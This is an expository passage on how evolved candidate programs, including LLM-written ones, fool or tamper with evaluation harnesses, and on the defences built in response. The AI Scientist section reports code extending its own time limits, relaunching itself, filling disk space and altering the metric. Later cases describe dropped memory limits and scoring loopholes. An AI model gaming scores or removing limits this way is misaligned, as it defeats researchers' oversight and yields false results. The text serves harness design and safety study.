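PyGGI's manual, coinse's *PYGGI (Python General Framework for Genetic Improvement)*, includes a sample parser that takes the first number after "runtime:" as the score and rejects the candidate if the output mentions failed tests. If the parser also read the candidate's own output, a candidate could get a perfect time by printing "runtime: 0" before the test code printed the real figure. A random search would hardly ever produce such a candidate, because PyGGI builds its patches from code already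 in the program.

### Barriers around the candidate

Time limits and some separation between candidate and harness were common. Memory caps, protected files and network blocks were mostly up to the user.

If a candidate runs in its own process, the harness can kill it from outside. Inside a shared Java virtual machine, the harness can only signal a thread to stop, and a thread in a tight loop can keep running anyway. Petke and Brownlee ran into a related problem before they had evolved anything. Their target was Gson, a library that converts Java objects to the JSON text format and back, and two of its 1,051 tests started threads without shutting them down. When they ran those tests on the original program, Gin never finished unless they used an option that runs the tests in a separate virtual machine. They then corrected the two tests.

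Gin's manual describes this option as a way to handle projects with several threads, not as protection against faulty candidates. It still protects Gin, which keeps running if a candidate shuts down its own virtual machine. But a separate process doesn't prevent tampering, because two processes under the same user account can normally write to the same files.

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, GenProg's developers Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues ran ten searches on each of 105 bugs, with each search in its own virtual machine rented in the cloud. This protected the researchers' computers and kept the searches apart. But GenProg ran its candidate programs on the same machine as the search, so a candidate could still end the search that had produced it.

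The team later supplied ready-made virtual machines to other researchers. *ManyBugs/README* (Le Goues, 2014) tells users of these machines to unpack the test programs under /root, the home directory of the administrator account. If the candidates also ran under that account, as this suggests, ordinary file permissions would not have stopped them from overwriting the test script.

The same harness includes a small program called limit, which the manual describes as a guard against infinite loops. It caps processor time, which a sleeping candidate hardly uses. Weimer had described sleeping candidates in 2013, but the manual, last updated in January 2016, still mentions only processor time.

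In the cloud study, each search could run for at most 12 hours, whatever the candidates were doing. At the cheaper rental rate of 7.4 cents an hour, a search lost to a sleeping candidate would cost at most 89 cents, so there was little financial reason to fix the problem. The lost search would still count as a failure to find a repair.

A limit on elapsed time stops looping and sleeping candidates, though not a second process that a candidate has left running. Even with a limit, such candidates can take a long time to test when the harness repeats tests. Petke and Brownlee allowed two seconds per test and ran each test 500 times, because a single run was too short to time reliably. A candidate that looped on one test would use 1,000 seconds, nearly 17 minutes, unless Gin stopped after the first failure. Their whole search took 22 minutes, so either Gin stopped early or such candidates were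 very rare.

The choice of clock also matters when the goal is speed. In *PYGGI* (2017), An, Kim and colleagues added a 50-millisecond sleep call to a small program, and the search removed it in all 50 repetitions. The delay would barely have affected a score based on processor time.

A memory cap would have prevented the crashes in which Linux killed GenProg, but it would not have stopped a program from filling the disk or sleeping. Monperrus's *Lab notes on compiling genprog* lists more than 100 command-line options for GenProg, none of which limits a candidate's memory, running time or network access. Users had to build such limits into their test scripts or their machines. Gin caps memory as a side effect of using separate Java virtual machines, each of which has a maximum size for the memory in which it stores objects.

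GenProg's published harness did not give each candidate fresh copies of the files, so one candidate's damage could reach the next. According to Le Goues, the build script copied a candidate's changed files into a single shared source tree and recompiled it "to save time and configuration energy", and the test script then mostly tested whatever program the tree contained. If one candidate deleted a test image, later candidates would not find it either. If a build failed and the script did not report the failure, the tests would run on the previous candidate's program, and the new candidate would get that program's score.

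The sample Java script from coinse prevents that last mistake with two lines. One stops the script at the first command that fails, and the other deletes all compiled files before each build. But PyGGI's users write their own scripts and may leave these lines out. Gin's manual recommends running the tool from inside the project's directory, in case the tests depend on fixed file locations. A candidate that deletes a file there may delete the user's working copy.

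Stopping the GenProg candidate from deleting its answer file would have required write protection. Fresh copies of the file would only have kept the false scores from spreading to other candidates, because the candidate could have deleted a fresh copy just as easily.

Blocking candidates' network access would have prevented the emails to developers, but none of the three manuals describes doing this. GenProg's team would have needed a block that applied only to candidates, because the harness also used the network. One option connects the harness to a server that stores test results, and in the cloud study each search stopped when another found a repair, so the machines needed some way to exchange messages. Blocking network access also would not have protected the local disk from candidates.

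### Checks on the tests

Before the search starts, GenProg runs a sanity check to confirm that the original program compiles, passes every test it should pass, and fails every test meant to expose the bug. Weimer calls this check GenProg's "earliest concession to reality". It caught a large share of the team's early problems reproducing bugs.

Other projects adopted similar checks. Gin includes a tool that runs all the tests on the unaltered program. Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, comes with a script, *sanity_check.pl*, that checks out each version of a project into a temporary directory and stops if any run fails.

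By default, GenProg runs its check only if it finds no saved copy of its analysis of the program. The ManyBugs downloads may include such a copy, so someone repeating a published experiment on a new machine could skip the check without noticing. GenProg also has an option to skip the tests that fail the check, which lets the search begin but leaves fewer tests to reject a bad patch.

A single check can also miss a test that gives random results. The faulty identifier test described earlier passes any program about one time in ten, so when it is used to expose a bug, it has a 90% chance of failing as expected on a single run. Le Goues and colleagues accepted a test only if it gave the same result in at least 100 trials. The identifier test would have a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of being accepted, about one in 38,000. A test that gives the wrong result in 1% of runs would still be accepted 37% of the time.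 The test that passes only before December 31, 2012 would also be accepted if checked in 2011, because it would give the same result all 100 times.

The sanity check has a larger weakness, which is that it runs only the original program. The original should pass every test except those that expose the bug, so among the remaining tests the check cannot detect one that passes every program. Weimer therefore proposed asking of any test whether it could be passed by the empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes with a segmentation fault. He gave two short tests to try these questions on. One passes any program that completes in 10 seconds, and the other passes any program whose output does not contain a certain bad string.

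| Program | Completes in 10 seconds | Bad string is absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty program | Passes, because it ends at once | Passes, because it prints nothing |
| Infinite loop | Fails | Passes if the harness stops it and then searches the output |
| Always crashes | Passes, unless the harness checks how it ended | Passes, unless the harness checks how it ended |

Combining the tests doesn't help much, since the empty program passes both. Each test needs to require something that only a working program produces. The first could check for the right output within 10 seconds, and the second for the expected output as well as the absence of the bad string.

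Asking these questions would have revealed many of the faults that the 2015 audit found. An empty program would have passed most of the libtiff tests, and a crash could count as a pass in the PHP tests. Both sets of tests came from the benchmark that Weimer and his colleagues had published in 2012, so the group had apparently not asked these questions about all of its own tests.

Answering the questions by experiment takes three extra runs of the test suite, one each with an empty program, a program that crashes and a program that loops forever. The first two finish quickly, but the infinite loop uses the full time limit on every test. With a 10-second limit, PHP's 8,471 tests would take about 23.5 hours one after another. A researcher could save time by using a shorter limit or trying one test of each kind.

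Tests that stop all three programs can still miss a loophole. The empty program would fail all five of the original GET tests for nullhttpd, but the patch that removed POST handling passed them. Mutation testing is a more demanding check that introduces many small faults into a program and counts how many the tests detect. Petke and Brownlee found that Gson's tests executed 83% of the lines but detected only 77% of the faults.

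### The 2018 collection as evidence

Much of what researchers know about interference comes from recollections, and the best-known collection of these is by Lehman and colleagues. The organisers asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They published 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and made their contributors co-authors.

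Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why such stories rarely appeared in papers. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists consider it out of place in a scientific report. The surprising event was often irrelevant to the research question or got in the way of answering it. Papers also conventionally describe the final successful experiments as if the researchers had done no others. If a candidate crashes the harness, for example, the researcher fixes the harness, repeats the run and publishes the second result.

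Some observations disappear even earlier, because the person who makes them doesn't see their importance. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, noticed that some simulated organisms kept a costly gene because it overlapped with an essential one. He thought this was probably an uninteresting quirk of the simulator until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature.

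First-hand testimony is good evidence that a failure can happen, since one reliable case is enough to show that. It is fairly good evidence of what the researcher saw and which change ended the problem, but weaker evidence of mechanisms and details, especially when the events happened twenty years earlier and the account includes no code or logs. For instance, the two accounts of the deleted answer file disagree about how many candidates benefited.

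The collection can't be used to estimate how often candidates interfere with their evaluation, because nobody knows how many experiments were run in total. The 90 submissions could come from 1,000 experiments or from 100,000. The number of failures is also unknown. Some researchers didn't reply, some had forgotten, and some had never noticed, since a false score only slightly better than its rivals' looks like ordinary progress.

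The editors' selection makes this worse, because they were unlikely to choose a story about a full disk for a collection of the field's best anecdotes. For the same reason, the number of stories of each kind doesn't show whether loopholes are more common than tampering.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common. Most experienced researchers may have seen a surprise even if few experiments produce one. If each experiment had a 1% chance of a memorable failure, a researcher who ran 200 experiments over a career would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. Such stories would then be common knowledge among experienced researchers, as the collection reports.

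The editors suggest a survey of how often researchers experience surprise, but acknowledge it would still depend on self-reports. Measuring interference directly would require a harness that records how every candidate program ended, which files it changed and which processes it left running.

### Better tests or closer inspection

Weimer concludes from these failures that a repair is only as good as the weaker of the repair technique and the test suite. If the technique scored 9 out of 10 and the test suite scored 3, the repairs would score 3, and a better technique would not improve them. He compares automated repair to a child who gets into the bath but doesn't wash because nobody asked for that.

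Weimer therefore wants researchers to measure the test suites they use or generate better ones. Several tools can already generate inputs that reach most of a program, but they mainly detect crashes because they can't determine the correct output. As an intermediate step, he proposes oracles that check only part of what a program should do. A tool could infer rules from the program's normal behaviour, then keep those that detect deliberately added faults. He points out that common behaviour isn't necessarily correct, and likens the approach to learning English grammar from student essays.

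An and colleagues' work with PyGGI supports his view on a small scale. On a faulty program that classifies triangles, the search found two patches that passed every test, but one of them was wrong. After the researchers added a single test, a triangle with sides 2, 2 and 1, the search avoided the wrong patch and found a repair in all 50 runs.

Lehman and colleagues put more emphasis on the experimenter's habits. They advise researchers to expect their fitness functions to be wrong, to look for ways to exploit their own designs as an adversary would, and to watch the evolved solutions regularly. A better measure can have a new loophole. When Peter Krčah changed his scoring rule to exclude simulated creatures that were merely tall, some scores improved nearly tenfold. He discovered only by watching the new creatures that they were somersaulting off long poles instead of jumping.

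The two positions are compatible. Weimer's slides also cover failures of sandboxing, and the collection describes many corrected fitness functions. They differ mainly in where to spend effort. Once someone has written a test, a computer can apply it to thousands of candidates, whereas inspection takes a person's time for every patch. Le Goues and colleagues wrote that developers must inspect GenProg's patches before using them, but they had not inspected all 318 distinct patches from their own study.

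Weimer's formula has no term for the test harness. It covers deleted answers and stalled searches only if "test suite" includes the code and files used to run the tests.

The Gson experiments partly support both sides. In the first, Petke and Brownlee used 78 tests, and the best patch made the program 19% faster by deleting a line that sets up date handling, but it failed several tests in the full suite. When they repeated the search with 585 tests, the best patch was 24% faster and passed all 1,050 tests they could run. The larger suite excluded the bad patch, as Weimer would predict.

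But after reading the new patch, Petke and Brownlee doubted it was correct. It swaps two lines that use the same list, so the second line now works with different contents. They also suspected that other activity on the computer could have caused the gain of 1.25 seconds over thousands of test runs.

Inspection can also show that a patch that looks wrong is harmless. In a repair experiment, Petke and Brownlee changed a plus sign to a minus in the calculation of a list's initial size. The search produced 210 candidate patches, of which 171 passed all 78 tests. The first of these replaced the minus with a multiplication sign, and Petke and Brownlee asked whether such patches were true fixes. In Java, the initial size only sets how much space to reserve. The list grows when it needs to, and only a negative size causes an error. The multiplication can't produce a negative number here, so the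 patch is harmless. It had the same test results as the doubtful swap, and only someone who knew how the code worked could tell the two apart.

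## Language models take over the writing of candidates, 2022 to mid-2025

The repair and improvement tools of the 2010s changed code at random, and a person had to work out afterwards what a patch did. From 2022, researchers began using large language models to write candidates. These models learn to continue text by training on huge collections of it, including human-written code. Most of the genetic programming loop stayed the same, so a candidate with a false score can still spread through the population. But the candidates are more capable, and the model that writes them may have some information about how they will be run and scored.

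### Several changes at once

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared random mutation with a language model at repairing a small program that reports whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. They planted up to five bugs in the program (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor) and gave each method one mutation step to repair them all. Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed as the number of bugs increased, and it never repaired all five in 100,000 attempts. The language model, which was fairly small and trained on edits programmers had made to code on GitHub, could repair all five in one step.

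Random mutation failed because it rarely repairs several bugs in one step. Suppose a step has a 1 in 20 chance of repairing any given bug, independently of the others. In 100,000 attempts, it will repair a single bug about 5,000 times and a pair of bugs about 250 times. The chance of repairing five bugs at once is 1 in 3.2 million, so the expected number of successes is 0.03. A programmer who notices one of four misnamed variables will probably correct the other three as well, and a model trained on programmers' edits tends to do the same.

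The low odds of random edits producing several lines that work together had also protected harnesses. Many of GenProg's accidents needed only one or two changes, such as a deleted statement or a misplaced call. Interference that needed four or five matching lines, for example to find a file, read it, change a number and save it, was practically impossible to produce this way. Language models routinely write such sequences because they are common in ordinary programs.

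Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024) note in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* that these methods keep the operators of genetic programming but implement them by prompting a model. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), for instance, crossover means putting up to three parent programs into the prompt and treating the model's continuation as their child. The children were often valid Python programs, whereas almost a third of GenProg's early variants did not compile.

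Candidates in ordinary Python also have no fixed set of building blocks. One of the evolved programs that Lehman and colleagues printed in 2022 imports NumPy, a library for numerical work, and never uses it. This import was harmless, but a different one could let a candidate delete files or start other programs. Because a candidate can import more building blocks, any restriction has to come from outside it.

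### Walking robots and a protected physics engine

In the main experiment of Evolution through Large Models, or ELM, the candidates were Python programs that described two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs. The Python interpreter ran each program to get a list of parts, and a simulator then measured how far the robot travelled in a fixed time. Programs added parts through a small interface that limited how strong the springs could be, how many could meet at one point and how close together the points could lie, to keep designs from breaking the physics engine.

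The interface checked the robot's parts but did not limit what else a program did while it ran. Lehman and colleagues describe no sandbox or time limit around the interpreter. They probably had at least a time limit, since their first 12 runs tested over 12 million programs and a single endless loop could have held up a run. Slow programs were also easy to produce. One of the hand-written starting programs compares pairs of points on an 8 by 3 grid, which takes 216 comparisons. If the model changed both numbers to 300, the program would make about two billion comparisons.

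The team also varied how much of a program the model could edit. Two of the four starting programs used the same routine to lay out a grid of masses, but the model could rewrite that routine in only one of them. The searches that began with the editable routine, or with another program that arranged masses in a circle, found high-scoring robots whose chaotic movements seemed to suit only the flat ground of the test. These robots were poor starting points for designs meant for other terrain. Because the score was accurate for flat ground, this was a loophole, milder than the bugs that Karl Sims's swimming creatures had exploited.

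The researchers dealt with it by leaving the circular program's runs out of later training. They also found that a model first trained on results from the fixed routine could later edit the routine without going back to chaotic designs, and its robots scored higher than those from the fixed version.

ELM's selection method would have slowed the spread of any trick that produced a false score. The search sorted robots by height, width and mass into 1,728 bins and kept the highest-scoring robot in each. It then picked each parent from a random occupied bin, regardless of its score. With all the bins full, a robot with a false score would be chosen as the parent about once in 1,728 selections, unless children using the same trick came to occupy other bins.

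### One evolved function in a fixed program

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google DeepMind's FunSearch and presented it as an advance on ELM. The user can supply a nearly complete program and have the model rewrite only one function.

One of their tasks was the cap set problem, which is to collect as many vectors as possible without including any three that add up to zero. The vectors are lists of 0s, 1s and 2s, and sums wrap round after 2. The model writes a function that gives each vector a priority. A fixed loop then goes through the vectors in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a forbidden triple. Even a useless function yields a valid collection, though probably a small one. The search starts from a function that returns zero for every vector.

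This arrangement restores much of the protection that restricted languages used to give. The candidate may contain any Python code, but the rest of the program uses only the number it returns. A candidate can't score well by returning nothing, as the sorting program with the empty list did, because fixed code builds, checks and counts the collection.

FunSearch discards any program that exceeds a time or memory limit or produces an invalid output. It builds its prompts from programs that ran correctly, so the model doesn't receive the failed program or an error message about the limit.

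The system also avoided the delays that slow candidates used to cause. It typically ran about 150 evaluators, each taking a new program when it was free, so one looping program did not hold up a whole generation. The published results required on the order of a million programs. If 5% of them had looped until a one-minute limit, they would have used 50,000 minutes, or about five and a half hours of each evaluator's time.

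In the example that Romera-Paredes and colleagues print, the evolved function and the scoring code run in the same program. The loop passes each vector to the evolved function without copying it, and NumPy normally lets a function change such a vector in place. A candidate that did this would alter the list from which the fixed code builds its collection, much as EURISKO's switch from APPEND to NCONC altered lists that other code was using. The score might then be wrong, depending on how strictly the final check examines each entry. Passing a copy would prevent the problem.

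The answers are easy to recheck. For vectors with eight entries, FunSearch found a collection of 512, larger than any previously known. For any two vectors, exactly one third vector brings the sum to zero, so a separate program only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that this third vector is not in the collection. A false score could waste computer time, but this check would expose it before publication.

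A program with a false score could still take over the search. FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called islands, and periodically replaces the worst half of them with copies of top programs from the others. Suppose one of ten islands contains a program with an unbeatable false score. That island always survives. If each of the five replacements copies from a surviving island at random, the program will be on two islands on average after the first round, four after the second and about eight after the third. The islands delay a takeover by a few rounds.

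### What AlphaEvolve's model can see

*AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a later Google DeepMind system that combines evolutionary search with code written by language models to work on a broad range of scientific and engineering problems. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the scoring code. A fault in that code may therefore be the user's, as with PyGGI.

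According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the user also marks a block of code for the model to edit, and the code around it stays fixed. By default the model receives only that block. An option adds the fixed code to the prompt, and Google highly recommends it when the model has to reason about the structure of a complex program.

The extra context helps a model write code that fits the rest of the program. But if the fixed code includes part of the scoring, it also shows the model how the score is calculated. No earlier operator could use this information, because random mutations don't depend on whether the harness has a weakness. Hiding the code is a weak defence by itself, since a running candidate may still be able to access it, and a model may infer how a typical harness works from the many examples in its training data.

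A speed score is harder to verify than a cap set. Anyone can check the vectors in a cap set without knowing how the program found them. A running time is only a measurement, so confirming it requires running the program again with a trustworthy clock and making sure that it did all the work.

### The AI Scientist and its time limits

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave language models nearly the whole research process. Their system proposes an idea in machine learning, edits a small experiment script to test it, runs the script and writes a paper about the results. The system is only loosely related to genetic programming. It keeps an archive of ideas and uses a model to produce variations on them, but its scores come from a simulated peer review.

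Unlike FunSearch, when a script fails or runs out of time, the system returns the error to its coding assistant, Aider, which rewrites the script and tries again up to four times. Even with these retries, many scripts never worked. In the work on small language models, the system completed experiments for 94 of the 172 ideas that passed the novelty check.

Lu and colleagues report that when an experiment exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote a script that relaunched itself, and the number of Python processes grew until someone intervened. Another script saved a copy of the neural network after every training step and took up nearly a terabyte. The closest older cases are the GenProg candidates that avoided a limit on processor time by sleeping and those that used up the machine's memory.

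The system had what Lu and colleagues call "minimal direct sandboxing". They advise users to run it in a container, limit its storage and block its internet access except to the database it uses to search the literature. GenProg's developers had recommended a sandbox in 2009. Lu and colleagues give no figures for how often such incidents happened, and write only of "one run" or "some cases".

People disagreed about what the time-limit edits meant. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind the project, wrote in its announcement that the system sometimes modified and launched its own execution script to increase its chance of success. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes an objection by Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the project in depth. He wrote that Aider shows a model an error and asks for a fix, so a model that learns of a time-out can be expected to remove the limit.

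Koppel's explanation is simpler, and it fits the published account without supposing that the model wanted more resources. But the problem is no less serious for someone building a harness. In earlier systems, a harmful change had to arise by chance and then usually had to raise a score before it could spread. Here the harness prompted the model for a change that would remove the error, and raising the limit was one of the obvious answers.

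Even a weak tendency of this kind adds up over many retries. If a model raises the limit in 1% of its responses to time-outs, it has nearly a 4% chance of doing so at least once in four retries. Among 50 ideas that use all four retries on time-outs, about two would contain such an edit.

The edits to the time limit may not have worked. In the code that Sakana released, Aider edits the experiment script, but a separate file starts each experiment and enforces the limit. The published example of such an edit seems to change a timer inside the script, which would not have given the experiment more time. The relaunching script and the terabyte of saved networks did have real effects, and a time limit on the first process would not necessarily have stopped the copies it launched.

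The experiment script also contained much of the measurement. It trained a model, calculated the model's error and saved the result, and Aider could edit all of these steps. Lu and colleagues found that a few ideas for language models got better results by leaking information about the text that the model was supposed to predict. A model that is given the next letter can easily predict it. Such a leak is a loophole if the error calculation stays intact. In other cases the system changed the measure and then compared the new figure with a baseline calculated using the old measure.

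The second fault doesn't quite fit the definition of interference as something a running candidate does. The writer had changed the scoring code before the candidate started, so a sandbox around the running script would not help. The harness needs to calculate the final score with code that the writer cannot edit.

This freedom to edit was sometimes useful. The researchers had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates, and in every run that produced a paper, the system had fixed the resulting error. A harness that allowed no changes outside the experiment might have rejected all of those runs because of the researchers' mistake.

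### The link to the 2018 collection

Lu and colleagues cite the 2018 collection of anecdotes right after describing the edits to the time limit. Jeff Clune, one of the collection's editors, was also a senior author of their paper, so the team knew about the older cases. They still released the system with little sandboxing and left users to add more.

The earlier link is less direct. Joel Lehman was first author of both the collection and the 2022 paper on ELM. The ELM paper thanks Clune for his comments but does not cite the collection. FunSearch's developers cite the ELM paper as the work they built on.

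Lehman and Clune also co-wrote a sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. Researchers recounted 16 of them first-hand, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public accounts. Dharna and colleagues argue that the newest models have not removed the old failures and can make them worse. The incidents in the AI Scientist are consistent with that, but a curated collection can't show whether such failures have become more frequent, for the same reasons the first one couldn't.

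### An agent that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied evolutionary search to coding agents, programs that use a language model to work on other programs. The language model stays fixed, and the search changes the code around it, such as the agent's editing tools. In each of 80 rounds, the system chooses a parent from an archive and has it write a modified version of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if the agent can still edit code. Over the rounds, performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the Polyglot benchmark.

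The closest older design is EURISKO, where Lenat eventually had to protect a small part of the code from the rules. Zhang and colleagues designed their system from the start so that agents would not change the code that chooses parents and maintains the archive. But each agent can run commands on the machine, so leaving that code out of the agents' task is not enough to protect it. The team reports using safety precautions such as sandboxing and human oversight in all experiments. Three of its members had worked on the AI Scientist, which had little sandboxing a year earlier.

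Before a parent agent modifies itself, it analyses the logs of its benchmark runs and proposes a new feature. This makes the search more efficient, since the parent can concentrate on tasks it failed, but it also means the harness must protect the logs. If an agent's own code writes any part of them, a modified agent could change the evidence used for the next proposal, just as H59 changed the list of discoverers in EURISKO. During Polyglot tasks, Zhang and colleagues withheld the final test results from the agents, although the public leaderboard lets an agent see them once.

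The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at improving itself. Sandboxing doesn't test that assumption. If an agent got its score through a loophole, the system would choose it as a parent more often, and it would then write some of the next agents. A false score can therefore change how later programs are written, whereas in GenProg it affected which programs survived but left the mutation operator unchanged.

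The archive limits the damage from a false score because it keeps every agent that can still edit code, and each has some chance of becoming a parent. A researcher who found and corrected the score could continue from older agents instead of starting again. Descendants of the agent with that score would still need new tests, since their code might contain the same trick.

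## Repeated failures and new defences, late 2025 to 2026

By late 2025, researchers outside Google could run searches like AlphaEvolve's with open-source imitations such as OpenEvolve. They applied these tools to cloud computing, memory management and the training of language models, and several groups reported failures. Most of the failures involved loopholes, and few involved tampering. In the clearest case of tampering, the model removed a limit from the program's text before it ran.

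### Answers with most of the work missing

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three open-source systems on ten problems from computer systems research. Each run took at most 100 rounds and cost no more than about $30. Most of the harnesses tested candidates in a simulator, which is much faster than running a real data centre.

One problem was balancing load across graphics processors (GPUs). Some large language models contain many smaller networks called experts, and each piece of text goes to only a few of them. Some experts are busier than others, so a program has to spread them, along with extra copies of the busiest ones, over the GPUs. Half of the score depended on how fast this program ran and half on how evenly it spread the load. Evenness was the average load per GPU divided by the largest, so two GPUs with loads of 60 and 40 would get 50/60, or 0.83.

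One candidate got a high score for evenness by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero. In a model with 256 experts, that would leave about eight to place, and a few experts are easy to spread evenly when there is plenty of room for copies. A language model using this program would have lost nearly all of its experts. Cheng and colleagues closed this loophole, which resembles that of the sorting program that returned an empty list, by requiring at least one copy of every expert. With that rule in place, the search still found a program that balanced loads as evenly as an unpublished one from a leading AI company and ran about 13 times as fast.

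Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, with a program meant to save memory. While a language model reads a prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word). For long prompts this store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy ranks the tokens and keeps the data for only the most important ones. The harness then measures how well the model does on a set of tasks using the remaining data.

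One mutation deleted the slice `[-k:]`, which had limited a ranked list to its last k entries, so the candidate kept every token. Because the model lost no information, the candidate got an artificially high score although it saved no memory. At the strongest compression in the study, a prompt of 4,096 tokens should shrink to about 490.

This was another loophole, and exploiting it took only one small deletion, which GenProg's random mutations could also have produced. Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening the checks on the list. A policy that picks individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats and no positions outside the prompt. Otherwise, the harness marks the output invalid instead of giving it a low score.

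The rule is looser for policies that keep tokens in blocks of 20, because the permitted number rarely divides into whole blocks. Their lists of kept tokens must not be empty, repeat a token or include tokens from outside the prompt, and must be equally long for every prompt in a batch. A list of all the tokens meets those conditions, so the protection depends on the code that decides how many blocks to keep, and on whether a candidate can change that code.

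Faults of this kind are more serious when the real gains are small. In the last stage of the project, the starting program already scored about 91.2 on the main benchmark, and evolution raised this to 91.4, so a false gain of one point would have been about five times the real one. The larger improvements came when the researchers changed which features the program could use and how strongly it had to compress.

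The third case comes from a problem about copying data between clouds as cheaply as possible. The model was supposed to improve only the function that finds a route, but in some runs it could rewrite the whole file. One rewritten program left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90%. If every part costs the same to send, sending one part in ten would give this reduction.

This case is harder to classify because it depends on where the code that sends the data belongs. If it is part of the solution, the program used a loophole. If it is part of the harness, the model edited the harness, as the AI Scientist's models did when they changed how a result was calculated. Either way, the harness could have rejected the program by checking that all the data arrived.

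### A missing memory limit

In another of Cheng and colleagues' problems, the program had to place language models on GPUs at the lowest cost. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory cannot hold three models of 40 gigabytes each, so the file included a variable with the memory limit. When the search allowed full rewrites, the model writing the program returned a new file without this variable. The code that needed the variable then raised an error, but the new program caught it and continued, so nothing enforced the limit.

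This case is the closest to tampering, although the model made the change when it wrote the candidate, before the candidate ran. The change may not have targeted the limit. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5, one of the two models they used, tends to write long programs that handle many unusual cases. Such programs often catch any error and continue, so they would treat any missing variable the same way. Random mutation could also have deleted the variable, but it would rarely have added the error handling that kept the program running.

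A fourth case, from a problem about teams of cooperating language models, is described too briefly to classify. Some candidates skipped one stage of the evaluation and got high scores without doing the whole task. They may have interfered with the harness, or the harness may have already allowed programs to bypass that stage.

Cheng and colleagues report that full rewrites made such failures much more frequent and harder to spot than edits confined to a marked part of the file did, but they give no counts. The claim is plausible, since a model that returns a whole file can drop a line by failing to copy it. They recommend starting with confined edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before allowing full rewrites, the user should remove from the file any code that the model has no reason to change.

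Confining edits to a marked part of the program would not have prevented the load-balancing failure, because assigning weights was the candidate's job. It also doesn't restrict what the program does once it runs. In Python, code inside the marked part can often change variables outside it if both run in the same process. The evolved functions in FunSearch, for example, could have changed the vectors they received.

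Storing a limit where the model can't change it also makes it safer to let the model repair its failures. Cheng and colleagues tested automatic retries, and in one run a candidate reached the limit of 600 seconds, but the retry produced a version that took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of that run. The AI Scientist's models had sometimes responded to the same kind of error by trying to extend the limit, which can't work if the limit is in a file that the model can't edit.

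The markers around an editable block are normally just comments, so other code has to enforce them. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) enforces edit limits on whole directories. It evolves scaffolds, this section's term for the prompts, tools and control code that surround a language model when it works as an agent. Many papers call these harnesses. An edit to the agent's tools can write only to certain directories, and an edit to its control flow only to others. The software reverses any change elsewhere.

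The same system also checks the reasons for an edit. Before each change, a model reads the logs and writes a diagnosis that quotes the evidence. The software confirms that the log file exists and contains the exact quotation, which must be at least 24 characters long. If this check fails, the model tries again, and if it fails a second time, the edit goes ahead without the diagnosis. The check catches invented error messages, but not real ones that have nothing to do with the fault.

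### Settings that the harness supplies

Confining the model to one part of a file is less attractive if an improvement could come from anywhere in the program. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model on eight GPUs as quickly as possible until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on text it has not seen. A lower loss means better predictions. People had already cut the time from 45 minutes to just under three by changing many parts of the program.

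Jin and colleagues let the model edit any of the code, but their harness replaces certain settings when the candidate runs. For example, if a candidate specifies an easier text or shorter passages for the final test, the harness replaces them with the official text and passage length.

The harness also calculates the loss with its own function, since a candidate could otherwise define a loss that is always low. It protects the masks that hide other documents and later words from the model. If later words weren't hidden, a model could see the word it was supposed to predict, the same kind of leak that appeared in the AI Scientist's experiments.

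Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this approach prevents the search from discovering a better way to calculate the loss, because the harness discards every attempt. They suggest that a later version could check whether a new loss function is equivalent to the official one. That would be difficult in general, for the same reason that no program can decide whether any given program halts, but it might work for simple formulas.

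Supplying the settings also protects only what someone thought to list. The search ranked programs by average time per training step multiplied by final loss, with lower products ranking higher. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. A program that learned nothing but took a tenth of the usual time per step would therefore have about a third of the product of one that reached a loss of 3.28 at the usual speed, and would rank well above it.

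Jin and colleagues counted a program as a success only if it reached the required loss. This rule keeps programs that miss the loss out of the results, but the formula alone would not stop them from becoming parents. After trying about 900 programs, the search had found one that took 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record. In describing their safeguards, Jin and colleagues don't report how often a candidate had changed a protected setting.

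### Scoring code outside the sandbox

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) moved the scoring code out of the candidates' reach. It tested how well nine language models could improve an agent's scaffold. Each model revised a single scaffold up to 20 times, so there was no population, but the cycle of changing, running and scoring a program was the same as in evolutionary search. After each revision, a fixed language model used the scaffold on 160 practice tasks. The final scaffold was then tested on 448 new tasks.

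The scoring code, the totals and the count of revisions stay on the host, the machine that manages the sandboxes. Each task starts in a fresh workspace with a read-only copy of the scaffold and a task description that omits the answer. The agent can't delete the answer file, as GenProg's candidate did, because the file isn't in the workspace. It also can't leave anything behind for the next task.

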